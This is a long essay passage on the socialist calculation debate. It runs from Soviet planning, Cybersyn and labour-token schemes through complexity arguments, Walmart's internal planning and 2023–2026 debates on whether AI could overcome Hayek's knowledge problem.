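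The same rule discouraged new methods. If a factory proposed a technical improvement, the planners added the expected saving to its target and penalised the manager if the saving didn't appear. Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist hostile to the Soviet government, quotes a Soviet source which said that such rewards often became "a method of rewarding technical stagnation". He also quotes the secretary of the Moscow regional party committee, who had no obvious reason to invent the problem, complaining that many managers were clinging to obsolete equipment to fulfil the plan.

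By most Western estimates, Soviet output grew fastest in the 1950s, when planners worked with paper and abacuses, and slowest in the 1980s, when they had thousands of computers. This is weak evidence that arithmetic was not the main obstacle to planning, because much else changed in those decades, including the supply of labour from the countryside.

Incentives look like a larger problem than the shortage of computing, partly because they help explain that shortage. Ministries that would not share machines or data were responding to their own budgets, much as factory managers were. A supercomputer in Moscow in 1970 would have solved the equations, but with padded coefficients. It might also have caught some of the padding by comparing thousands of factories, though nobody was able to test this.

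### Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

Chile tried something smaller and got part of it running. After Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970, his government took over factories faster than it could find people to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development agency, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer. Beer applied cybernetics, the science of control and communication, to managing companies. He came to Santiago that November, and he and the Chilean team built what became known as Cybersyn. The fullest history is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

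Engineers visited a factory, charted how materials moved through it, and chose about ten numbers to track, typically including stocks of raw materials, output, energy use and the share of workers who were absent. The factory sent these figures to Santiago by telex, a network of linked teleprinters, and staff entered them into a mainframe computer.

Beer's method compared three levels of output. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a textile mill makes 80 bolts of cloth a day. It could make 100 with its present machines and staff, and 125 if the state removed its bottlenecks. Dividing 80 by 100 gives 0.8, which measures how well the mill is using what it has. Dividing 100 by 125 also gives 0.8, which indicates how much investment might add. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.64, a measure of overall performance.

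Software then checked whether a change in one of these ratios was ordinary variation or the start of a trend. If it looked like a trend, the mill got a warning first and had a set period to fix the problem. The warning went to the committee for its industry only if the mill failed, and then further up if necessary. Beer meant this to protect the factories' independence, since the centre would hear only about trouble that the people on the spot couldn't handle. This addresses part of Hayek's point about local knowledge, though it relies on the mill to report its troubles honestly.

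The best-known part of Cybersyn is the operations room, with seven swivel chairs and screens on the walls. The team finished a prototype, but officials never governed from it. Cybersyn's economic simulator also stayed experimental. The telex network was the part that mattered in practice. In October 1972, truck owners went on strike to bring the government down, and officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open, which trucks were still running and which factories were about to run out of supplies. They then sent what they had to where it was needed most.

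During the strike, people read the messages and made the decisions. The computer did little of this work, although Beer's admirers often present the episode as proof of socialist planning by computer. A good telephone system might have worked nearly as well. The government survived the strike, but Allende also brought military officers into his cabinet to end it, so nobody can say how much the network contributed.

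Medina reports that by May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some degree. On 11 September a military coup overthrew Allende, and the new regime abandoned the project. It had lasted less than two years, during strikes, shortages and inflation of several hundred per cent. There is no comparison group, and output figures from such a period would be weak evidence of the system's effect.

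Cybersyn was designed to detect problems, not to work out what Chile should produce. It had no accounting prices and no equivalent of Leontief's equation for the whole economy. Its record supports the modest claim that fast reports from factories help a government in an emergency. Medina also finds that the engineers who modelled the factories dealt mostly with managers and technical staff and rarely with workers, although Beer and Allende both wanted workers to take part.

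### Planning in hours of labour

Lange, who had answered Mises in the 1930s by proposing a price-setting board, came to think that computers made the board unnecessary. In "The Computer and the Market", an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, he wrote that one could now put the equations on an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", but he didn't want to abolish it. He accepted that computers had limited capacity, that markets already worked, and that socialist countries would go on using markets. He thought computers had their greatest advantage in planning long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to what people will need in twenty years.

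The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell went much further in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). In their scheme, a worker receives one labour token for each hour of work, less taxes, and spends the tokens on goods. The shop cancels each token when someone uses it, like a train ticket, so nobody can lend tokens or build up capital. Each product carries a figure for the total labour that went into it and its materials.

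The steel and coal table shows how they get that figure. Suppose a unit of steel takes 4 hours of direct work and a unit of coal takes 6. A computer starts from those numbers and adds the labour in the inputs. Steel then comes to 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 hours, and coal to 7.8. But making those inputs also took inputs, so the computer repeats the sum with the new figures and gets about 8.6 hours for steel and 8.9 for coal. After enough rounds, both settle at 10 hours.

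Shops may sell above or below the labour figure to clear their stocks. The planners expand production if coal that took 10 hours to produce sells out at 12 tokens, and cut production if it will sell only at 8. This resembles Lange's rule for his board, except that consumers' choices guide the plan only for consumer goods. Citizens vote on broad questions such as how much to spend on health care or investment, and computers work out the inputs.

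Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme still depends on honest reports. If the steelworks again claim to need 0.5 units of coal, the labour figure rises from 10 hours to about 11.6 for steel and 10.5 for coal. The false number therefore distorts every price in the economy as well as the plan.

Mises had objected that labour time ignores scarce materials. In the clinic example, suppose a tonne of steel contains 40 hours of labour. The heavy frame then takes 800 hours and the light one 940, so the planners choose the heavy frame every time. They run out of steel after 80 clinics, when a mixture of the two frames would have given 100. If the steelworks can expand, the mistake is temporary, because the country can then have all the steel it wants at 40 hours a tonne and the heavy frame really is more economical. The mistake is lasting for something that nobody can make more of, such as land or a rare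 ore. Cockshott and Cottrell leave the conservation of such resources largely to political decision, so their common unit, labour time, does not account for the scarcity Mises said it ignored.

### How the work grows with the number of goods

Shalizi wrote his 2012 essay for a seminar on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Kantorovich and the Soviet planners. He asked how many steps a computer needs to find the best plan. For linear programming with n quantities to choose and m limits to respect, the best guarantee he could cite is that the number of steps grows in proportion to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε), where ε is the error the planner will accept. If m rises along with n, this is roughly n^3.5.

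Doubling the number of goods then multiplies the work by about eleven. A thousand times more goods means about 30 billion times more work.

The economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and size of brown shoe separately. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with that many quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, the plan has 12 billion quantities, and solving it takes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Goods that spoil or that people need on particular dates make the problem harder still.

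Lange's board would have set prices and left the rest to firms. This doesn't obviously make planning easier, because the best known methods for finding the optimal prices take as much work as finding the optimal plan. Shalizi also notes that linear programming assumes there are no fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred. No general method can efficiently solve large planning problems with fixed costs, though he adds that the proofs that markets are efficient also fail with them.

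**Sparse tables.** Cockshott replies that most entries in a real input-output table are zero. A full table for 12 million products would have 144 trillion entries, but if each product uses about 200 others directly, only 2.4 billion are nonzero, and the computer can skip the rest. The work in each round of the labour-time calculation then grows in proportion to the number of products, and the number of rounds depends mainly on the accuracy planners want. A thousand times as many products would therefore take about a thousand times as much work, which an ordinary data centre can manage.

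Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepts this calculation but denies that it solves the planning problem. He was answering a paper Cockshott had published in 1990, and he says he had not read the 1993 book. The sparse method takes a list of desired outputs and one fixed recipe for each, and adds up the inputs. A planner can use it to calculate that 80 heavy-framed clinics need 800 tonnes of steel, but not to discover that 50 heavy and 50 light would be better, because someone has already chosen the frame. To find a good plan, the planner would have to repeat the calculation many times.

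Shalizi seems right about that, but his own figure of a thousand years is less secure. It starts from the speed of practical programs, then assumes that the work grows at the worst-case rate, n to the power 3.5. In the worst case, a problem with 12 million goods would take about 6 × 10^24 steps, or something like two million years on a 2012 desktop computer. Yet he reports that such a computer could solve real problems of this size in minutes. Real problems are evidently far easier than the worst case, largely because they too are sparse. For an economy, the work would probably grow by somewhere between a thousand and 30 billion times.

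The fastest supercomputers now do more than 10^18 operations a second, about ten million times as many as that desktop. If the work could be divided evenly among such a machine's processors, Shalizi's thousand years would fall to about an hour, or about a week if his one second is really three minutes. He warns that the work can be divided this way only if the problem splits into nearly separate parts, and that an economy may not, since every industry needs labour.

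**Approximate plans.** A socialist could also argue for a good plan instead of the best one, but by Shalizi's formula this saves little work. Accepting an error of one part in a hundred instead of one in a million reduces the work by only two-thirds. That figure applies to a plan guaranteed to be close to the best. A planner could instead start from last year's plan and improve it for as long as time allowed, with no guarantee. The fair comparison would then be with what markets achieve, which isn't an optimum either. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which people who trade in pairs settle on prices after an amount of work that grows with the square of the number of goods, so a thousand times more goods takes a million times more work, spread among all the traders. That is much faster than the best guarantee for a central planner, but the final prices depend on who happened to trade with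 whom first.

### Who sets the objective

Someone has to tell a computer what to maximise, however fast it is. In the clinic example, the goal was the number of clinics. Suppose the health ministry decides that a heavy-framed clinic should count as two, because it will last twice as long. With the same steel, labour and techniques, the best plan is now 80 heavy clinics and no light ones, which leaves 23,000 hours of labour idle. The accounting price of an hour, which had been high enough to rule out some designs, falls to zero.

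Shalizi treats choosing the mix of goods to produce as a separate difficulty from computing time. Kantorovich had avoided it by assuming a "given assortment", in which the planners fix the proportions, say three nappies to every towel, and the computer works out how to make as much as possible in those proportions. But somebody still has to choose the proportions for millions of goods, and no one has real preferences about most of them.

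Citizens could debate and vote on summaries of rival plans. After a vote for "hospitals first", for example, the planning office would still have to fill in the details, and Shalizi objects that these depend on values as much as the summary does. A dictator would have the same problem, because he is only one person and would also have to leave the details to the office.

Markets also have a built-in objective, since they weight people's wants by the money behind them. Shalizi is scathing about this, but he values the feedback markets provide. People are often wrong about what they will want, and producers find out when goods don't sell.

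Cockshott and Cottrell's tokens would supply some of that feedback, since planners would expand production of whatever sold above its labour figure. Shalizi responded to a similar suggestion that if people exchange tokens for goods, he fails to see why it isn't a market. The disagreement is partly about the word "market". In the token scheme nobody owns a factory or lives off capital, which is most of what socialists wanted, and many of them could accept people buying goods much as they do under capitalism. But the tokens don't help with goods that people don't buy individually, such as hospitals and railways, so planners would still have to choose weights for those.

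### Jack Ma and the planners inside Walmart

In November 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted that planning, though not the Soviet kind, would play a growing part in the economy over the next thirty years. He thought companies and governments now had enough data to see the market's "invisible hand" at work and so anticipate it.

Ma had better data on shopping than almost anyone alive, but it came from customers choosing among priced goods from competing sellers. Alibaba can learn from its records that shoppers bought fewer umbrellas when the price rose by a tenth. It would learn much less from them about an economy where planners had replaced the sellers and fixed the price.

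Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski make a more careful case in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). They start from the fact that big companies don't use markets internally. Walmart's managers use a great deal of software to allocate goods to shops and routes to lorry drivers, instead of having warehouses sell to the shops and drivers bid for the routes. Phillips and Rozworski compare the company's economy to that of Sweden or Switzerland, and conclude that planning on a national scale already works.

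Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, made a related point in 1991, in a passage that Shalizi quotes. He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Green areas would fill most of the view in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

Phillips and Rozworski also explain why planning can work better than trading within a supply chain. Suppose customers start buying 110 cases of soup a week instead of 100. A shop that tracks only its own stock orders 120, to cover the sales and rebuild its stock. The wholesaler sees orders rise by 20% and asks the factory for 140. The factory prepares for a 40% rise when customers are buying only 10% more, and a few weeks later all three businesses have too much soup. Walmart reduces these swings by sharing data from its tills with suppliers, so the factory knows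 that customers are buying 110 cases.

Their contrasting case is Sears, an American department store chain. Its chairman, Eddie Lampert, split the company into dozens of units that kept their own accounts and charged one another for services. The units fought over advertising space and staff, and Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. This is weak evidence that the split caused the bankruptcy, because Sears had been losing customers to Walmart and others long before Lampert took over.

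Walmart's sales also can't be compared directly with Sweden's GDP. GDP counts only the value a country adds, while Walmart's sales of about $500 billion in 2018 included what it had paid its suppliers. Subtracting the cost of the goods leaves roughly a quarter of that sum, and Walmart does not plan how most of those goods are made.

The main objection from economists in Mises's tradition is that Walmart buys and sells at prices that come from outside the company. When its managers choose between a second warehouse and fifty more lorries, they compare the costs in dollars, using rents, wages and diesel prices that thousands of other firms have helped to set by bidding for the same land, drivers and fuel. Mises had already made the same point about state-owned firms in capitalist countries. If a whole economy were run as a single firm, it would have no outside markets from which to take its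 prices.

A planned country could still use foreign prices, as the Soviet bloc did when it based prices for trade among its members on averages of world market prices, or calculate its own accounting prices by Kantorovich's method. But Walmart's planners have an easier job, because profit gives them a goal that is, in Shalizi's words, "both unambiguous and blinkered". Shalizi later granted that other goals could be just as clear. Even with a clear goal, a national planner would have to get figures for steel, labour and techniques from people who may gain by distorting them, whereas Walmart can check many of its suppliers' claims by asking a competitor for a quote.

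## Since 2023: whether machine learning removes the knowledge problem

In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether communism would work if AI ran it, and doubted that it would. He conceded that AI might handle the volume of information that earlier planners could not, but thought Hayek's objection was about more than computing power. *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, in the newsletter Quoth the Raven, still counts him among economists who "have even entertained the idea".

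Cockshott and Shalizi had argued about how fast a computer could solve a plan once somebody supplied the figures. A machine learning program, however, can pick up patterns from recordings, sensor readings and sales without anyone putting them into words. If it can learn what shippers and shop managers know in this way, Hayek was wrong to think that such knowledge has to stay with them. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this idea mathematically in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*.

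### Two cafés and a head office

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a head office and two local managers, who could be running cafés in the same chain. Each café has equipment that is useless unless somebody knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They ask who should own the equipment. No contract can cover everything a manager ought to learn about her customers, so she will learn only as much as her share of the proceeds makes worthwhile. Her share depends on her bargaining position when the three divide the proceeds.

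They divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could have joined. Because the managers can't team up without head office, a manager who works an extra hour gets a third of what that hour adds to the whole chain, a sixth of what it would add if only she and head office were working together, and half of what it would add if she worked alone.

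The outcome then depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more her effort is worth when head office directs both cafés' assets together instead of hers alone. The local autonomy measure, α, is the share of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could realise without head office.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra hour spent learning local tastes adds $60 when she and head office run her café as a pair, λ is 1.8 and α is 0.2. If she owns the café, the hour earns her $16, made up of $10 from the pair (a sixth of $60) and $6 from what she could do alone (half of $12). Her third of what the hour adds to the whole chain is the same whoever owns the café, so it can be left out of the comparison.

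If head office owns both cafés but the managers keep their knowledge in their heads, the manager has no café to fall back on. She loses the $6, so her hour earns $10 instead of $16. Head office gains nothing when it bargains with her, because the second café is useless without the other manager's knowledge, so its own incentives don't change. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is. This is the model's Proposition 2, which restates Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot."

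If AI can copy the managers' knowledge, head office can own both cafés and everything needed to run them. It can then coordinate the two even when it is bargaining with only one manager, so her hour adds $108, of which she gets a sixth, or $18. Both she and head office have more reason to make the effort than when she was an owner. Proposition 1 shows that, in general, central ownership produces more whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 in this example.

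The result is sensitive to α. If AI also lets the manager do half as well on her own as she does with head office, α is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 2.5. She would then earn $25 for the hour as an owner, against $18 as an employee. The model no longer guarantees that central ownership is better, though it still could be, because the rule is sufficient but not necessary and head office's own effort might matter a great deal. The slides for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025), which list OpenAI as one of Hitzig's affiliations, use a simpler version with one entrepreneur. In that version, transferable knowledge only makes central ownership possible, and the better arrangement depends on whose effort is worth more.

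### Knowledge that moves outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto gives reasons to expect a higher α. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's local routines are often already in the manual, while much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, with the people who understand marketing and supply chains. AI could make that knowledge available outside headquarters. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might not need the chain.

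Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI can strengthen the periphery too, though they expect coordination to favour the centre wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. In their slides, they answer this point with "maybe" and cite tests in which a single AI agent beat a team of agents. Those tests compare programs on tasks such as searching for information, so they are weak evidence about whether an independent café can compete with a chain.

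*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, supports both sides. They followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company had introduced an assistant that learned from past conversations and suggested replies. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most, apparently because the assistant passed on the best workers' habits. So the software captured know-how that nobody had written down. It also gave novices that know-how, as Goldfarb would predict, but the company kept control of the software.

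That last detail matters more than Goldfarb acknowledges. He expects AI to spread quickly, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. He also cites Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where the platform coordinates sellers who make their own decisions. But a seller who rents all her forecasting from a platform can lose access overnight, and the platform learns about her trade as she uses it. Whether α rises or falls depends on who owns the trained model as well as on how many people can use one.

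### A head office with a hundred cafés

Even if all the knowledge can travel, somebody at the centre has to make use of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore add a limit, K, on how many of N local units head office can process. If the units are alike, central ownership produces more whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and α at 0.2, a head office that can keep track of only ten would need a λ of about 12. If it can keep track of fifty, it needs 2.4, and if it can keep track of them all, 1.2. With λ at 1.8, it needs to keep track of 67. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising K quickly. By some estimates, a person can consciously reason about as little as 60 bits a second, whereas by 2025 a language model could take in hundreds of pages at a time, or a couple of thousand in some cases, and look up more as needed.

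The formula also weakens Goldfarb's reply. An α of 0.5 was enough to overturn the result for two cafés, but for a hundred cafés the threshold for λ is only about 1.5 when head office can process everything, so a λ of 1.8 still exceeds it. However, this assumes that coordinating a café with any other unit multiplies its value by the same λ, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call a strong assumption. Two cafés that share a bakery gain from joint decisions, but most pairs of businesses in an economy are more like a café and a shipyard, which gain very little.

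Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that would keep decisions local. AI does badly in rare situations with few examples to learn from, and people are still better at reading faces and handling awkward objects. High-speed trading and drones need decisions faster than a distant controller could respond. Competition law may block mergers, and people may want a human judge. They expect the first of these limits to shrink, and say that doubting this means doubting the premise of the volume they were writing for, that AI will do all the cognitive work people do. Their prediction therefore depends on that premise. They add that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. That is a large exception, since Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change.

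### Figures on concentration

In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops from headquarters, using a computer system to set when each shop should mix dough, which varieties it should promote and when it should hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give these cases along with figures for the United States as a whole.

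| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest retailers' share of retail sales | under 15% (1970s) | over 40% (2025) |
| Share of retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees | over 50% (1982) | about 25% (2017) |
| Single-shop firms' share of retail sales and jobs | about a half (1977) | about a third (2007) |
| Buyouts by private equity that added to a company it already owned | 43% (2002) | almost 72% (2020) |
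| Ten largest firms' share of stock market value | about 19% (2010) | about 38% (2025) |

Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested more in information technology grew more, mostly in sales rather than staff.

Nearly all of this happened before anyone could have used a large language model to run a shop. The figures fit the idea that cheaper information helps big firms, but most of that help came from barcodes and satellites, and looser enforcement of competition law may also have contributed. Concentration is also different from central planning, because four chains that compete for customers and bid for the same warehouses still produce the prices that a central planner would lack.

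### From a café chain to an economy

Goldfarb has "quibbles with the leap" from the model to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, but he leaves them for others to pursue. The problem lies in the model's assumptions. The café chain, like Walmart, buys its flour at outside prices. Bargaining always succeeds, and nobody at head office misjudges what customers want. The model treats knowledge like an oven, as something a party either has or lacks. It can therefore help decide who should own the ovens, but it can't show how a planner would value flour if nobody traded it.

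Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela had already made that objection in "On the Feasibility of Technosocialism" (2023). Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) brought the article to general readers. Like Mises, Boettke and Candela accept the socialist aim of raising the living standards of the poorest and dispute only the means. They restate his argument about capital goods and stress that without profit and loss, nobody can tell which of the many feasible projects are worth the resources they use.

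The economist Lynne Kiesling builds on their argument in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. She accuses Lange's heirs of confusing economic calculation with computation, which is only the processing of data. In her account, data are what remains after people have perceived a situation, interpreted it and acted. She quotes Stephen Phelan, who thinks a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it doesn't care which outcome it gets. People have to tell it that a profit or an unharmed pedestrian matters.

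Kiesling seems right about values but less convincing about facts. An AI purchasing agent with a budget can notice a late delivery, try another supplier and remember which one was reliable. Like a hired buyer, it can do this without caring about steel. Kantorovich's accounting prices also show that exchange ratios don't require owners, at least for goods and methods that the planner already knows about. But somebody still has to say what the purchases are for, and a whole economy has no single goal such as profit. Shalizi had already found this difficulty in choosing what a plan should maximise.

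A stricter school considers even this discussion a distraction. *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (Property and Freedom Society, 2026) argues that the obstacle to planning is the lack of private ownership, not the lack of information. On this view, Amazon can calculate because it and everyone it deals with have property rights, while a minister in a socialist Estonia could not, however small the country. This argument makes AI irrelevant by definition, and it has the same weakness as Mises's original case, which mostly asserted that only owners could generate useful prices.

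### Learning what nobody can put into words

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates the point about tacit knowledge with the example of a bank manager. A local business owner asks her to extend a loan, and she senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but she experiences these as one impression and couldn't list them.

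The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that learning the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. He was right about theory, but self-driving cars learned largely from examples, so a machine may be able to learn a skill that people can't explain. The Cosmos Institute accepts this but replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager interprets people's intentions. It adds that somebody has to choose what the machine records. If the bank keeps only a transcript of a conversation, for example, the system can't learn what the pauses meant.

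A bank could test much of this by giving the manager and the system the same applicants and comparing how many defaults each predicts. If the system does as well using only the transcript and the accounts, the pauses didn't matter much. A bank normally learns only about the loans it grants, but a system that can approve loans could grant a few doubtful ones to see whether they are repaid. The Cosmos Institute's response to such systems is that "A reward function can't evaluate its own weights". That is true, so people must decide how much a default matters compared with a ruined family business, but the system may still predict the default.

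The objection is stronger where results are rare or take years to appear, because there is less to learn from. A lender sees thousands of car loans repaid or defaulted on every month, while a planner deciding whether a region needs a deep-water port may see two comparable cases in a lifetime.

### Products that don't exist yet

Other critics take up Hayek's argument about discovery. The Cosmos Institute repeats a story by the economist Israel Kirzner in which a mother pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. The toy is marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not seen the opportunity, and a planner with complete data could miss opportunities in the same way.

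Sony's Walkman is a real example. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it in 1979 although surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. According to the Cosmos Institute, no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have led to it, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

But the Walkman is an awkward example for opponents of central direction, because Morita was near the top of a large corporation and overruled the people below him. His success shows that surveys are a poor guide to new products and that somebody has to pay for a trial, and an AI planner could pay for trials too. A market also lets an inventor who is refused by one investor try another. If five investors judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of backing a product that would succeed, the chance that at least one backs it is 67%. With a single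 planner who is as likely to back it as each investor, the chance is 20%.

A planner could imitate this with five differently trained AI systems, each with its own budget, but would still need a way to decide which to shut down. Even without a planner, firms that all consult the same AI model could lose much of the benefit of independent judgement.

Martinelli (2024) writes in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. He recasts the question in a framework that AI researchers also use, in which an agent observes its environment, acts, sees the result and adjusts. The framework helps show why AI's success elsewhere may not carry over to planning. A chess program can play millions of games and start again after each loss, but a national planner has one economy and can't reset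 it. An accurate simulation would help, but building one takes the knowledge that the planner hoped to gain from it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated planners and acknowledges that it does not yet give the planner and the market the same discovery problem.

### People who respond to the plan

The Cosmos Institute's final objection is that the economy keeps changing while the planner studies it. People's wants and expectations come partly from taking part in markets, so a plan that replaced markets would also change the wants and expectations of the people it was meant to serve.

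A system that updates its estimates every day copes well with changing tastes, which retailers already track in markets. Deliberate evasion is harder to handle. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* predicts that under central control entrepreneurs would hold back investment and consumers would hoard or barter, which would make the planner's data unreliable.

A planner who distrusts the padded reports from the steelworks in the earlier example could estimate the plant's capacity from its electricity bill. Once the manager works this out, she can idle some furnaces so that the plant looks smaller than it is. If the planner adds cameras, she can arrange the yard to mislead them. Machine learning would help both of them, since the plant can use AI to prepare its reports. The planner might well catch more cheating than Soviet officials did, but each new measure becomes less reliable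 once people's bonuses depend on it.

Faster learning also doesn't replace the check that Hayek saw in markets, where hoarding costs a firm money. A planner could charge managers for what they order, but the charge would restrain them only if they lost something they cared about by overspending.

### Whether the sums are impossible

Gmeiner and Harper (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, treat the viability of planning as an open question again because the classic arguments against it are decades old and don't account for how much technology has changed. This is a fair reply to arguments based on limited computing power or coarse statistics, but it doesn't answer the claims about untried products or managers' motives, which never depended on 1940s technology.

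Some supporters of planning make the same distinction. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which calls markets "exceptionally undemocratic", treats computation as a solved problem. But it accepts that the argument about knowledge is "still very valid", because an optimal planner would not know what to compute.

Some opponents of planning still make the older argument that it would take too much computation. In *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?*, Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, calculates that a million goods would involve nearly 500 billion pairs to compare. That is correct if every pair needs its own exchange rate, but with a common unit of account, such as Kantorovich's, a million goods need only a million prices. Boboc also cites Lucas Engelhardt's estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion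 people would mean solving 480 trillion equations, which would take a leading supercomputer about 10.5 quintillion years. That is roughly the result if every equation is treated as linked to every other, so that the work grows with the cube of their number. Most of those links don't exist, as Cockshott pointed out about input-output tables, and a program that skipped them would need a tiny fraction of that time. Boboc also makes Hayek's argument about discovery, which is better.

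In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026), the mathematician Rafał Komendarczyk, Block and two colleagues set out Mises's theory of human action as axioms in formal logic. They define economic calculation as deciding whether any feasible allocation achieves a given target. They say this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can give the right answer in every case, but they only sketch this result and leave the proof to future work.

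The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can predict, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Komendarczyk and colleagues say that once they add production to their axioms, the theory contains an imaginary economy for every program and input. If reaching the target in that economy corresponds to the program stopping, then a planning method that never failed would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

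A theorem of this kind would rule out much less than it seems to. It would cover every economy the axioms allow, including ones designed to imitate an awkward computer program, but a planner has to deal with only one. Programmers routinely prove that a particular program will stop, even though no method works for every program. Undecidability also depends on processes that can run without limit. A ministry choosing among fifty projects for next year faces about a quadrillion combinations. That number is finite, so a computer could in principle check them all. A planner also doesn't need a perfect answer to improve on last year's plan.

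The theorem would not favour markets either. If the rules firms and traders use to make decisions could run on a computer, a market made up of them would be no better at solving an undecidable problem. Komendarczyk and colleagues present the claim as a fact about their class of models, which adds to the arguments of Mises and Hayek but does not replace them.

### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, applied Hayek's argument against central planning to the AI industry. A few companies train most AI models and then freeze them, so the models learn little from the people who use them. Thinking Machines argues that this repeats the planner's mistake. Intelligence alone is enough for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, but a chef or shopkeeper works with local know-how that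 keeps changing. The company proposes letting each organisation train and own its own model.

Thinking Machines sells tools for doing this, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also accepts more of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument than it first appears to, because a restaurant that trains a model on its chef's work turns her know-how into something it can copy and sell. Keeping the model makes the restaurant less dependent on AI suppliers, but it may also make the chef easier to replace. If a chain later buys the restaurant, it also gets her know-how.

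The Wall Street Journal reported on the essay, and the economist Donald Boudreaux quoted the passage about Hayek on his blog, commenting that markets can no more be replaced by AI than "by an abacus" (DBx 2026). His comparison is too hasty, because AI, unlike an abacus, can learn from examples.

Advocates of planning had come to mean something more modest by it. *Управление будущим* ("Managing the Future", 2026), a column published that month in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, presented AI as a tool of economic planning. It gave China's strategic planning as the model and also cited the International Monetary Fund's growing acceptance of industrial policy. Governments that plan this way choose which industries to support and leave most prices to the market, so Mises's objection hardly applies to them.

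The Cosmos Institute describes another halfway position, proposed by Klingefjord and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute. AI intermediaries would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver, instead of for hours worked or attention captured. The Cosmos Institute objects that the software would then have to define what is good for people. That danger seems smaller than under a single plan, as long as the intermediaries compete and dissatisfied customers can leave.

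In 2026, Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu repeated Acemoglu's question of whether AI undermines the best argument against a centrally planned economy. The Dutch pension manager APG reported the question that September in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) and answered no, again because of discovery, giving the example that nobody was asking for an iPhone in 2006. APG granted that AI could run its own experiments, but somebody would still have to choose among them.

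These answers concern a planner who replaces the market entirely. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay replied that its argument leaves room for a society dramatically more centralised than today's, which he took to be Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's actual claim. Most of the evidence fits greater centralisation within a market economy. Machine learning has made some tacit knowledge transferable and has greatly increased how much information one organisation can process. Both changes let a firm direct more from the centre while still buying at market prices.

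APG ended with the possibility of a single AI company controlling much of a country's production and information and working closely with its government. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) had relayed a similar warning in March about extreme economic and political concentration. A company could reach that position by buying its competitors and suppliers one at a time, without anyone voting for a planned economy. Each purchase would leave it with fewer outside prices to use in its calculations.

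## 2020 to 2026: experiments in which AI sets rules or runs a small economy

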